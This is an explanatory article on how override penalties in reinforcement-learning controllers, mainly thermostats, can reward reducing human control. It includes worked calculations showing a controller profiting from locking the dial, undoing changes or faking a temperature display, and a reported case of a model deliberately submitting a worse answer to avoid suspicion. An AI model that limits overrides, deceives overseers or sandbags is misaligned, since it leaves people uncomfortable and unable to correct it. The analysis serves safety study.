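# Reward signals that penalise human overrides of an automated controller, and the incentive they create to reduce human control

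## Learning controllers, rewards and manual overrides

Suppose that a designer programs a learning thermostat, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, to lose a point whenever somebody changes its setting by hand, and to lose as few points as possible. People turn the dial when they are too cold or too warm, so the designer expects the thermostat to learn which temperatures they like. But the number of lost points depends both on how often people want a different temperature and on how often they manage to get one. A week without a lost point may mean that the occupants are comfortable, that the dial has jammed, or that every new setting reverts after a minute and the occupants have given up. The score is the same in each case, so learning from the score alone does not favour keeping the occupants comfortable over preventing them from changing the temperature.

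Thermostats are the simplest example, but the engineers who train controllers on signals of this kind work mostly with robots and use methods from reinforcement learning.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation. For a thermostat, the state might be the room temperature, the hour and whether anyone is home. The agent then takes an *action*, such as lowering the setting by three degrees, and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and it changes this policy to collect more reward over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces this loop with a simpler thermostat that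 has one state variable and two possible actions. Everything outside the agent's choices is part of its environment, so the occupant and the occupant's dial belong to it in the same way as the weather and the radiator.

An action that pays now can cost something later, so the agent's objective is the *discounted return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards that follow time t:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

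Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 per cent, so a reward ten steps after the immediate one has about 35 per cent of its full weight.

The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the average return the agent would get if it took action a in state s and followed its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of Q only needs to pick the action with the highest estimate.

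A small calculation shows how a late penalty bears on an early choice. One evening the thermostat can either hold the room at 20 degrees or let it fall to 17. Letting it fall saves energy, for which the designer awards half a point at once. At the next step the occupant notices nothing. At the step after that she is cold and turns the dial up, and the thermostat loses its point. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards,

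Q(lower) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.31,

while holding the room at 20 degrees is worth 0. Holding is therefore the better choice, even though lowering was the only action that earned anything at the time. A more short-sighted thermostat reaches the opposite result: at γ = 0.5 the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, and lowering is worth +0.25.

The learning program can calculate the same figure backwards, without being given the whole evening's events in advance, by using its estimate for each step to correct its estimate for the step before. The last step is worth −1. The one before it is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the original decision is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.9), which is −0.31 again. Over many evenings, the penalty lowers the program's estimate for the decision that led to it.

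Q is an average, so if the occupant turns the dial on only half of such evenings, the expected penalty halves and lowering is worth 0.5 − 0.405, or about +0.1. The thermostat should now let the room go cold. The calculation is the same whatever her reason for leaving the dial alone on the other evenings.

### Overrides and override penalties

An *override* occurs when a person replaces a setting or action chosen by the controller. Robotics papers call this an intervention. An *override penalty* is a negative reward that the controller receives because of an override. *MILE* (2025), a paper on modelling when operators step in, describes two ways robotics researchers have built such a penalty. They either add a cost term to an objective that already contains a task reward, or use a relabelling in which overrides receive a negative reward and everything else receives zero.

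The relabelling is the simpler of the two. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested a version on simulated and real robots in which the step that leads to an override earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The method needs no task reward. Anything the robot learns from the reward signal about inserting a peg comes from the moments when a person stepped in, and discounting spreads the penalty over the steps before.

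Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the blame by hand. Their robot arm earns a reward for finishing its task, and it also loses a little on each of the I steps that precede an override:

r′ₜ₋ᵢ = rₜ₋ᵢ − λρⁱ, for i = 0, …, I − 1.

The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and ρ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how quickly the penalty shrinks for earlier steps. For example, with λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and I = 3, the last step before the override loses 0.2, the one before it 0.1 and the one before that 0.05. Earlier steps are penalised less because it is less certain that they had anything to do with the override. Iavorskaia and colleagues chose λ so that the penalty would not overwhelm the reward for success.

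A designer can also penalise the discomfort that an override is supposed to indicate. In *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*, Lee, He and colleagues (2021) trained a climate controller for a simulated office. A statistical model gave the probability that the occupant felt cold, comfortable or hot at each air temperature, and the training penalised discomfort. The controller would gain nothing if the thermostat dial jammed, because the simulated occupant would be just as cold. In a real building, nobody can determine discomfort from a model with certainty, and overrides are one of the easier signs of it to observe, which is a large part of the appeal of penalising them.

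Whether an uncomfortable occupant adjusts the dial successfully depends on her *ability to override*, which is how likely a person who wants to override is to notice the need, act, and have the change take effect. A controller can reduce this ability at any of these steps. A display that shows the wrong temperature keeps the occupant from noticing the need, a locked cover keeps her from acting, and a setting that reverts keeps her change from taking effect.

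Models of the person overriding a controller tend not to separate the ability to override from the wish to do so. *Q-OIL* (2026), for instance, represents the person by two functions: a gate that determines when she intervenes and a policy that determines how. The gate's output is whether an override happens, which depends on both the wish and the ability. An occupant who wants a warmer room on eight evenings out of ten and succeeds in half of her attempts produces four overrides, the same number as an occupant who wants it on four evenings and always succeeds. Combining wish and ability is harmless for many purposes, since a robotics laboratory normally makes sure that its operator can see the robot and reach the controls, but not when the controller's own actions can change the ability.

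### Changing a setting, blocking an action, taking over, switching off

Papers use "intervention" and "interruption" for several different events, and the differences affect what a penalty does.

When an occupant changes a setting, the thermostat keeps running and works towards the new target. One turn of the dial can set the temperature for a whole night, but it counts as one override, so the thermostat loses one point. The override corrects the thermostat's behaviour without changing its reward function.

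When a human overseer blocks an action, the agent still chooses what to do next. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated agent that moves one square at a time across a small grid, towards a goal worth +1 and past lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer withholds the move, and the agent stays on its square and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It gets no sign that a person was involved. In this example the overseer also penalises the blocked move, but an overseer could block a move without changing the reward. The paper gives separate procedures for blocking actions, for having a human choose every action, and for having a human change the rewards that reach the agent.

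In a takeover, the person supplies the actions for a while and then hands control back. In the experiments of Iavorskaia and colleagues, the operator steered the robot arm with a hand-held controller whenever its motion looked likely to end in failure or damage, and let go once the arm was back in a state from which it could recover. Luo and colleagues likewise let the expert steer for a few steps, several times in one attempt if needed. Unlike a block, a takeover shows the learner what a person would do. The penalty need not depend on how long the takeover lasts. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises the method of Luo and colleagues, the negative reward attaches to the onset of the intervention, so a brief nudge and a long rescue incur the same penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues also cap the number of takeovers they penalise in each attempt.

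Switching the system off ends its control and all later rewards, good or bad. Halting a robot during training has a smaller effect, because another run usually follows. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier navigation system that learned to predict where its user would halt the robot and then avoided those places.

### Lost reward and direct penalties

An override can lower an agent's return even when the reward function doesn't mention overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns 0. This reduces the expected reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot has more reason to stay inside and sort. Losing the reward for the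 box is enough to shift the robot away from the task its owners cared about more, without any explicit penalty for being shut down.

If each shutdown also carries a direct penalty of 1, fetching a box is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, which strengthens the case for staying inside. In this example the lost reward and the penalty both discourage the agent from risking an override, but some overrides increase reward. A robot arm might insert a peg successfully in 40 per cent of attempts by itself and in 90 per cent when an operator takes over near the end. If success is worth 1 and there is no penalty, the takeover raises the expected reward by 0.5, so an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to allow it or even to bring it about. A total penalty of 0.2 reduces the net gain to 0.3, and a total penalty of 0.6 turns it into a net loss of 0.1. An override can raise or lower later rewards, depending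 on what the person does with the controls, but the direct penalty always counts against it.

The scheme of Luo and colleagues is at one extreme, because its only reward signal is a penalty. No step can earn more than 0, so an override takes no task reward away from the robot, and all it loses is the −1. A permanent shutdown without a penalty would score as well as flawless work. The warehouse robot, by contrast, faces no penalty for being overridden but stands to lose a lot of future reward.

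Removing the penalty for overrides does not by itself remove the incentive to limit human control. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed action can differ from the one their policy selected, with no added penalty for the difference. Some learning algorithms ignore these changes, but others favour policies that steer towards situations where the changes have less effect. Langlois and Everitt give the examples of hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance.

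Research on switches of that kind goes under two names. The *off-switch problem* is how to build an agent that has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model it as a game between a human who can press the switch and a robot that can disable it. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion for systems that cooperate with whatever their creators regard as a corrective intervention. Corrigibility is the broader of the two, since a thermostat that never interferes with its power switch but disables its dial would pass as safe to switch off but would not be corrigible.

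## What an override tells the controller

A designer who penalises overrides has to assume that people override a controller when it has made a mistake and leave it alone when it hasn't. People override mistakes fairly reliably, but they less reliably leave the controller alone when it is right. This caused difficulties in one of the earliest systems to learn from overrides in an ordinary home.

### The Adaptive House

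In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted out a former schoolhouse near Boulder with sensors and a system that controlled its heating, lighting, ventilation and hot water. The system was ACHE, short for adaptive control of home environments. As Mozer explains in *The Neural Network House*, it had to anticipate what the occupants needed and also save energy. Either aim is easy to achieve alone: keep the house at 70°F (21°C) all day, or switch everything off. To trade one against the other, Mozer expressed both in dollars and had ACHE minimise the expected average cost

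J(t₀) = E[ lim κ→∞ (1/κ) Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ], summed from t = t₀ + 1 to t₀ + κ.

Here xₜ is the state of the house in interval t and uₜ is the control decision. e(uₜ) is the energy cost of that decision, d(xₜ) is the discomfort cost, and κ is the number of intervals in the average. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising J maximises average reward.

Discomfort has no market price, so Mozer needed what he called a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor to weigh the discomfort that ACHE inferred from overrides against the price of energy. He tried basing the factor on the working time that an uncomfortable person loses, and also tried adjusting it over several months according to how much the occupants were willing to pay for gas and electricity. For the lighting, *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, lists a charge of $0.01 for each device that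 somebody adjusted by hand and an electricity price of $0.072 per kilowatt-hour. At that price a 100-watt lamp costs 0.72 cents an hour, so one manual adjustment cost ACHE as much as leaving the lamp on for 83 minutes. The largest room had seven banks of lights, and an occupant who adjusted all of them cost ACHE seven cents.

ACHE learned its lighting settings through a short sequence of trials:

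1. The occupant enters a room for the first time. ACHE starts from the assumption that she has no preference about lighting, so it leaves the light off, which costs nothing.
2. She turns the light on. ACHE incurs the discomfort charge and learns that darkness costs more in this situation than the electricity for some light.
3. The next time she comes in, ACHE turns the light on. It has no reason to expect her to prefer one intensity to another, so it picks the lowest, which is the cheapest.
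4. She turns the light up, and ACHE incurs the charge again.
5. On the following visit ACHE picks a higher intensity. If she leaves it alone, ACHE keeps it.

According to Mozer, three or four trials were enough to find the lowest intensity that the occupant would accept. But after she chose a particular brightness at step 2, ACHE gave her the dimmest one available at step 3. The penalty indicated that darkness was wrong but carried no information about which brightness she wanted.

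Mozer had considered using her choices more directly, by training a supervised learner on examples in which each setting she chose was the correct answer for that situation. He rejected this because the learner would have copied her settings without taking the energy bill into account.

### Testing the occupant

ACHE continued to look for savings after it had found an acceptable setting. Its exploration rate was 5 per cent, so about one decision in twenty differed from the one it estimated to be best. The lighting controller used these decisions to "test" the occupant with a lower intensity. If she did not complain, ACHE reduced its cost estimate for the dimmer light, and after enough tests without a complaint, the dimmer light became its normal choice.

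At Mozer's prices, two tests without an override could be enough to bring ACHE's cost estimate for a dim setting below the cost of full brightness. Suppose the occupant spends an hour in a room with a 100-watt lamp. Full brightness costs 0.72 cents, and a dimmer setting that draws half the power costs 0.36 cents. If she immediately turns the dimmer light up, the total is 1.72 cents, made up of one cent for the override and 0.72 for the brighter light. Suppose this has just happened, so ACHE's estimate for the dim setting is 1.72 cents, and each new result moves the estimate halfway towards the latest cost. One test without an override lowers it to (1.72 + 0.36)/2 = 1.04 cents, and a second lowers it to 0.70, which is less than the 0.72 cents for full brightness.

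If she objects the next time, the estimate rises again. Over many evenings, though, the dim setting has the lower average cost if she overrides it less than about 26 per cent of the time. An occupant who dislikes the dim light every evening but gets up to change it only one evening in five would therefore end up with dim light.

Mozer reported results from 24 days of lighting data in a later book chapter. For part of that period, a programming error assigned some costs to the wrong decisions, so the discomfort figures are poor evidence of how well ACHE learned. Most of the discomfort cost consisted of charges for manual adjustments, so even without the error, a falling cost could have meant that the occupant had stopped bothering to change the lights.

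### Why the discount factor was zero

The house needed to react quickly when somebody walked into a room, which required time steps of about 200 milliseconds. If a person takes ten seconds to reach the switch, the penalty arrives 50 steps after the decision that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty would have about 0.5% of its full weight.

Mozer's group avoided the problem by dividing time at events. When someone entered a room or the daylight changed, ACHE made one lighting decision, and it treated everything up to the next event as a single interval. An override now usually fell in the same interval as the decision it corrected. The learning rule was Q-learning, written here for costs, so that lower values are better:

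Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α [ c + γ min Q(x′, u′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate; c is the cost incurred in the interval; and the last term is the lowest estimated cost from the next state x′ onwards. Mozer set γ to zero for lighting, which removes the last term and makes Q a running average of the immediate costs of each decision in each state.

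This is consistent with the formula for J, which weights all intervals equally, as long as a decision does not affect costs in later intervals. The cheapest choice in each interval then also gives the lowest average cost. Mozer argued that lighting comes close to this because each new setting completely replaces the last. He also had to assume that ACHE's decisions did not affect when occupants entered a room, how long they stayed, or whether they reached for the switch.

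The assumption about behaviour is the least secure of these, and Mozer's own experience counts against it. He later remarked that the house and its inhabitant had trained each other, and he and his colleagues end their list of lessons from the project with "Mutual adaptation". Someone who has spent a month in dim rooms may react to them differently from someone who has just moved in.

Haddam, Cohen Boulakia and Barth simulated this dependence in *Accelerated Variant of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Light Control*. Their controller chooses how fast to dim a lamp, and the light fades until the user steps in or a time limit runs out. The user's reactions depend on the light's history as well as its current level. In one setting, the user has a long memory, so the same rate of dimming can provoke different reactions depending on what the controller did far in the past. This user was harder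 for the learning algorithms to handle than one with a medium-length memory. A running average of immediate costs, like ACHE's, would treat the user's changing reactions as noise.

The zero discount factor gave future complaints no weight, so ACHE could not favour a decision for reducing the occupant's complaints next month. Mozer did not intend this benefit, but other designers have proposed short horizons as a deliberate safeguard for this reason. However, ACHE still learned from whatever overrides occurred. If dim rooms had made the occupant less willing to use the switch, its estimates would have moved towards dimmer rooms without any planning.

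Mozer also proposed that the house announce what an override would cost, for instance when somebody turned up the thermostat. This helps the occupant, who may hear that two more degrees will cost 40 cents and decide to put on a jumper instead. But it changes what ACHE can infer when she leaves the thermostat alone. ACHE had treated an untouched thermostat as a sign that she was warm enough. Once prices are announced, she may instead be cold and unwilling to pay, and if the announced price is too high, that error may be the reason she stays cold.

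A heating controller could not use a discount factor of zero, because a furnace takes time to warm a house. The one in *The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, planned 120 minutes ahead in ten-minute steps. Occupants of the real house expressed discomfort by adjusting a control panel, but the researchers tested this controller in simulation and replaced the adjustments with a formula. Misery was zero within one degree of a fixed 22.5°C and grew with the square of the distance beyond that. At a salary of $28 an hour, and with the researchers' lower estimate of lost productivity, an occupied house at 19°C incurs about 29 cents of misery per hour for as long as it stays cold. The lighting controller, by contrast, was charged one cent per override, however long the occupant had put up with the light beforehand.

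### What it can mean that nobody overrides

Dalamagkidis et al. (2007) gave their building controller a discomfort signal from the user, assuming that people report only when they feel discomfort. If so, each report is good evidence of discomfort. But people could still feel discomfort without reporting it, so the assumption does not justify treating silence as approval.

The more likely an occupant is to turn up the thermostat when she is cold, the more strongly an evening without an override suggests that she is comfortable. Suppose there is an even chance that she is too cold, and that she never touches the dial when she is comfortable. If she turns it up nine times in ten when she is cold, an evening without an override raises the probability that she is comfortable from 50 to 91 per cent. If she turns it up only twice in ten, the probability rises to 56 per cent. If the dial has jammed,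 she can't turn it up even when she is cold, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

More evenings without an override add evidence that she is comfortable only if each one is a new chance for her to use the dial. If she turns it on two in ten uncomfortable evenings, ten independent evenings without an override would raise the probability that she is comfortable to about 90 per cent. But someone who gave up on the dial last month will leave it alone on all ten evenings, so the later evenings add no evidence to the first.

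There are at least five reasons for not overriding, and they call for different responses.

| Why nobody overrides | What the occupant wants | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| She is satisfied | The present setting | Ask her |
| She hasn't noticed | Another setting, once she knows what the present one is | Show her the actual temperature |
| She has got used to it | The present setting, after weeks of living with it | Restore the old setting for a while, then let her choose |
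| She has given up | Another setting, but she expects any change to be undone | Show her that a change now lasts |
| She cannot act | Another setting | Check whether she can reach and use the control |

Habituation is the hardest of these to judge. An occupant who has adapted to 19°C may be content, and a designer who wants to save energy may be pleased. But the controller helped to produce the occupant's preference, so that preference is weak evidence that the controller learned what she originally wanted.

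People also deal with discomfort in ways that no control panel records. *User Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Comfort Control* (Petre, 2018) lists physiological responses such as sweating and shivering among the ways occupants adapt to heat and cold. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 15 to 28 per cent of occupants remained dissatisfied with indoor conditions even though they could change the temperature setting.

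The absence of overrides is even harder to interpret in a shared office. Suppose four people share one dial, and at 22°C two are cold and two are warm. After a week of turning it up and down, they agree to leave it alone to keep the peace. The overrides stop, but all four are still uncomfortable. Even when someone does turn the dial, the override reflects only that person's preference. Lee and colleagues concluded that a real version of their simulated office would need a feedback interface with a voting system. Voting would at least let people register a preference even if they are unwilling to get up and risk annoying a colleague.

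A guest may not know where the thermostat is, or may think it rude to change the temperature in someone else's home. If she spends a week in the spare room at 17°C without touching the thermostat, a controller that tests its occupants will record a week of successful tests and use the setting it learned from them when the host next sleeps there. A controller that learns quickly is more prone to this error, because a short visit can outweigh more of what it learned before.

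When the occupant is asleep, the meaning of a missing override depends on the device. If the bedroom light is off and she leaves it off, she is almost certainly satisfied, but this is not evidence of what light she wants when she is awake. If the room is getting colder, she may not notice until the cold wakes her, several hours after the decision that caused it. Sensors do not solve this problem. ACHE's occupancy model kept a room marked as occupied when nothing moved, unless motion appeared next door, so it could indicate that someone was there but not whether she was awake to object.

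### Costs, labels and evidence

A controller can use an override in three ways. As a *penalty*, it reduces the controller's reward. As a *label*, it gives the correct setting for that situation, such as 21 degrees. As *evidence*, it updates a model of what the person wants, which the controller uses to work out its settings. ACHE's lighting controller used overrides as penalties. The alternative Mozer rejected would have used them as labels, and a more recent thermostat algorithm does this by imitating overrides.

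LightLearn, a lighting controller developed at the University of Texas at Austin, is closest to the third type. Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) ran it for eight weeks in five offices, where it derived personal set-points from each occupant's behaviour. UT Austin describes two phases. During training, a small computer records the light level, the switch position and whether anyone is present, and builds a model of the occupant's behaviour. It then calculates the policy with the highest cumulative reward under that model and uses it to switch the light.

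Participants said the lighting was slightly better than before. Park and colleagues also compared LightLearn with controllers based on schedules or presence sensors, and found that only LightLearn balanced comfort and energy use. They measured the hours of unmet comfort and also asked occupants for their opinion, which let them check the switch data in a way that was missing from ACHE's cost curve.

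Even with a model of the occupant, the absence of an override is ambiguous. A record of switch positions includes all the hours in which nobody touched the switch, and someone has to decide what those hours show. LightLearn also detected presence through the Bluetooth signals of phones and wearables, so a visitor without a recognised device could sit in a lit office without counting as an occupant. Unlike a bare penalty, a model lets the designer include other explanations for inaction, such as a person who dislikes the light but cannot reach the switch.

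Liang and colleagues' simulated controller uses the same record of overrides to respond to the occupant and to calculate its own penalty. The controller turns heating or cooling on or off every 15 minutes, and the occupant can reverse its choice. The record covers four hours and shows the direction of each override, "on" or "off", so the controller can adjust to what the occupant asked for. When an override occurs, the discomfort penalty is the sum of the weights of earlier overrides still in the record. An override i steps ago has the weight e − e^(i/16), where e is about 2.718. The penalty for a second override is therefore about 1.65 if it comes 15 minutes after the first, 1.07 after two hours and zero after four. As the formula stands, an isolated override carries no penalty either, although the controller loses a small bonus it would have earned had there been no override.

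That bonus builds the assumption about silence into the reward. The controller receives a small bonus for every 15-minute step in which the room is occupied and nobody overrides it, on the reasoning that a lack of feedback suggests no immediate need for change. If someone sleeps in the room for eight hours without waking, the controller receives 32 bonuses, whatever the temperature.

The simulated occupant in the same study does not fit the assumption behind the bonus. Her probability of overriding rises with the square of the distance from her preferred temperature, but only up to a cap, which Liang and colleagues included because practical constraints can keep people from responding even to significant discomfort. Once the probability reaches the cap, a colder room makes her more uncomfortable but no more likely to override, and the controller still receives its bonus each time she doesn't.

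### Learning from complaints alone

Korkusuz (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, tested how far the cost alone can take a controller. He simulated an office with one occupant and gave the controller −1 whenever she interacted with the thermostat to complain and 0 otherwise. There was no energy cost. The probability of a complaint at each 15-minute step was

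P(x) = min( k (e^(x−2) + e^(−x−2)), 1 )

with his default values for slope and shift. Here x is the predicted mean vote, a standard index of thermal comfort on which 0 is neutral, positive values are too warm, and values between −0.5 and 0.5 count as acceptable. The number k represents the occupant's general willingness to complain, which Korkusuz set to 0.1.

For comparison, he trained a second controller with the comfort index as its reward. It held the room at about 21°C, within the simulated occupant's optimum of 20 to 22°C. The controller that learned from complaints settled at about 25°C, where the index reached as high as 0.6, slightly outside the acceptable range. It had therefore learned roughly what she liked from her complaints, without direct access to her comfort.

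The formula helps to explain why the controller did no better. At the ideal temperature, P(0) is about 0.027, which gives 2.6 complaints over the 96 steps of a day. At an index of 0.6, it gives 3.1. The controller had to find the right temperature from a difference of about one complaint every two days, although the number of complaints varies by more than that from day to day. Korkusuz points out that a reward of −1 doesn't show the direction or size of the error, and that the complaint may come long after the room became uncomfortable.

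The controller did worse when he removed the complaints that the occupant made in ideal conditions, even though the remaining complaints should have been more meaningful. She now complained only about once a week during training, which gave the controller little to correct it. It chose a setting of 28°C, and the comfort index rose to nearly 1. Raising k, which makes her more willing to complain, did not reliably improve control either, because it multiplies complaints about good temperatures as well as bad ones.

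Korkusuz suggests that more occupants would make the signal more informative, because the number of simultaneous complaints would indicate how far the room was from the ideal. This works if people complain independently, but in an office, when one person goes to adjust the thermostat, the others have a reason not to.

His controller used a discount factor of 0.95, so unlike ACHE it took account of complaints several hours ahead. Planning that far ahead could not help it discourage the occupant, because its actions had no effect on k. A real thermostat might be able to lower k, for example by undoing the occupant's changes until she stops making them.

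## When limiting overrides pays better than satisfying the person

A thermostat that undoes an occupant's changes until she gives up provokes extra overrides at first and loses a point for each one. This raises its total reward only if it saves more points afterwards than it lost. We can estimate that saving with a short calculation.

### The break-even condition

A simple model divides time into equal periods, such as evenings. Each evening, the occupant has a chance p of finding the thermostat's setting unwelcome and, if she does, a chance q of overriding it. She never overrides a setting she likes, so q represents her ability to override. If the controller loses c points for each override, it loses c × p × q points per evening on average.

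Now give the controller something it can do once, at a cost of k points, that lowers q to q′ from the next evening onwards. Every later evening then costs it c·p·(q − q′) points less. With a discount factor γ, all those savings together are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the saving on a single evening. The act pays when

γ·c·p·(q − q′)/(1 − γ) > k.

This condition includes the occupant's discomfort before the act, as p, but not her comfort afterwards. The higher p is, the more reward the controller gains by limiting her. A controller that usually gets the temperature right has few overrides to prevent, so the incentive is strongest for a bad controller, which is the kind people most need to override.

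### A thermostat with a lock

Suppose the setting is unwelcome on one evening in five (p = 0.2), and the occupant overrides it on four out of five of those evenings (q = 0.8). The penalty for each override is one point, and the discount factor is 0.95. The thermostat also has a keypad lock, meant to keep children away from the dial. Turning the lock on restarts the boiler and wastes energy worth one point (k = 1). With the lock on, the occupant has to find the code before she can override the setting, and she does so on only one unwelcome evening in five (q′ = 0.2).

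The lock cuts the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.04 points an evening, a reduction of 0.12. At this discount factor, γ/(1 − γ) is 19, so the future reductions are worth 19 × 0.12 = 2.28 points. The controller loses 1 point by using the lock, so its net gain is 1.28 points.

The controller could also heat the house better, using an extra 0.06 points of energy an evening to reduce unwelcome settings to one evening in twenty (p = 0.05). The expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which also saves 0.12 an evening. Subtracting the energy leaves a gain of 0.06 an evening. From the next evening onwards, that is worth 19 × 0.06 = 1.14 points, 0.14 less than the lock.

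Once the lock is on, better heating lowers the controller's total reward. It would reduce the penalty from 0.04 to 0.01 points an evening, but the extra energy would subtract 0.06. The penalty depends on p multiplied by q, so when the lock cuts q to a quarter, the controller avoids only a quarter as much penalty by making the occupant comfortable.

| What the controller does | Overrides per 100 evenings | Unwelcome settings left uncorrected per 100 evenings | Net gain in points |
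|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Turns on the lock | 4 | 16 | 1.28 |
| Heats the house better | 4 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |

A designer who looks only at the override log will see overrides fall from 16 to four per hundred evenings whether the controller used the lock or the boiler. But the lock raises the occupant's uncorrected discomfort from 0.04 to 0.16 per evening, while better heating would have cut it to 0.01.

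No penalty size c makes the controller improve the heating and leave the dial alone. Locking the dial and improving the heating each reduce the penalty by 0.12c an evening, so c has no effect on which is better. If c is below about 0.44, neither is worthwhile. From there up to 2, the controller only locks the dial, and above 2 it also improves the heating.

The order of events does matter. If an engineer had improved the heating before delivery, the lock would save only 0.03 points an evening, or 0.57 in total, and the controller would have no reason to give up one point for it.

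These numbers are invented, and the margin between the options is small. If the lock cost 1.2 points, better heating would score higher. The result also depends on the lock lasting. If there were a 10 per cent chance each evening that the occupant removed it for good, the multiplier of 19 would shrink to about 6.6, and the savings of 0.79 would no longer cover the cost. The example therefore shows that a sensible-looking penalty can favour the lock, but not how often real penalties do.

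### The same choice with a shorter horizon

At γ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the lock saves 0.12 points but loses 1, leaving the controller 0.88 points worse off. Better heating still gains 0.06. At γ = 0 later savings don't count, so the lock loses one point. Better heating can still produce a net gain if the controller chooses it anew each evening, because the energy cost and the avoided override fall on the same evening. In this example the lock starts to produce a net gain at a discount factor of about 0.89 and overtakes better heating at about 0.94.

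A short horizon only removes the incentive for acts that reduce reward now and increase it later. If the thermostat can display 21 degrees when the room is at 18, and the occupant believes it, her ability to override falls that same evening without the controller giving up any reward. At γ = 0, a false display that lowers q from 0.8 to 0.2 immediately increases reward by 0.12 points, twice as much as better heating does.

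### Ways to reduce overrides

A lock and a false display are two of the ways to lower q. The ways below are ordered from the one the designer intended to the one that most directly takes control away from the occupant.

The controller can lower p by giving the person the temperature she likes, but p also falls if she comes to like a different temperature or if someone less particular replaces her. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated both effects in a news feed. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who saw little that appealed to them used the service less. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A training method that repeatedly copied the most accurate recommenders produced better predictions, but also changed users' interests more and replaced the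 audience faster. The equivalent in a shared house is a lodger who feels the cold and moves out, after which the overrides stop. Changes of taste are harder to judge, since people also change their minds for good reasons, and a designer who tried to prevent every such change would be interfering too.

A controller that avoids situations people watch can be careful or evasive. If the thermostat lets the house cool while everyone is out, it saves energy and bothers nobody. If it lets the bedroom cool at three in the morning, it avoids an override because the occupant is asleep. A controller can also avoid the task itself. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander that avoided interventions by staying away from the ground.

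Hiding what would alarm a person is nearly always harmful, because it works only if she would have acted on the truth. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". No override penalty was involved, but an agent that can do this could also keep an overseer from noticing that she should step in. A milder case is a display that rounds to whole degrees so the occupant doesn't react to fluctuations she can't feel.

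A person may welcome accurate price announcements like those Mozer proposed, even when they discourage her from turning up the thermostat. But a thermostat that exaggerates the price, beeps for a minute after every change, or undoes the change makes her stop adjusting it although she still wants a warmer room.

Delaying or disabling the control is the most plainly harmful of these, because it affects somebody who has already noticed the problem and reached for the dial. There are exceptions, such as air conditioners that wait a few minutes before restarting to protect the compressor, or a keypad lock that a parent wants. The lock in the example is objectionable because the controller turned it on, against the interests of the person it shut out.

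When it is unclear whether a method reduces overrides by satisfying the occupant or by limiting her control, a useful test is whether she would still leave the setting alone if she could see what the controller was doing and easily change it.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation gives a trained controller a reason to limit its occupant only if four things hold:

1. The controller's actions can affect her ability to override.
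2. Training reaches those actions and picks up their effect on the penalty.
3. The controller's horizon is long enough for the savings to repay the cost.
4. Nothing else in the reward outweighs the savings.

An ordinary thermostat may have no incentive to limit overrides, because it has no lock to turn on and no way to misreport the temperature. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) provides a way to check this, using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. With a lock, the chain runs from the decision to the occupant's ability to override, then to the number of overrides, and then to the penalty. If nothing the thermostat does affects the occupant's ability to override, the first link is missing and the thermostat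 has no incentive to limit that ability.

Very few controllers are that limited. A controller that chooses a new temperature every 15 minutes can reverse the occupant's change at the next step, using the same action it uses for everything else. Suppose the occupant turns the dial up, the controller turns it back down, and she turns it up again. The controller loses one point for that second override. If the experience discourages her from trying on most later evenings, so that q falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then c, p, q, q′ and k all have the same values as for the lock, and the gain is again 1.28.

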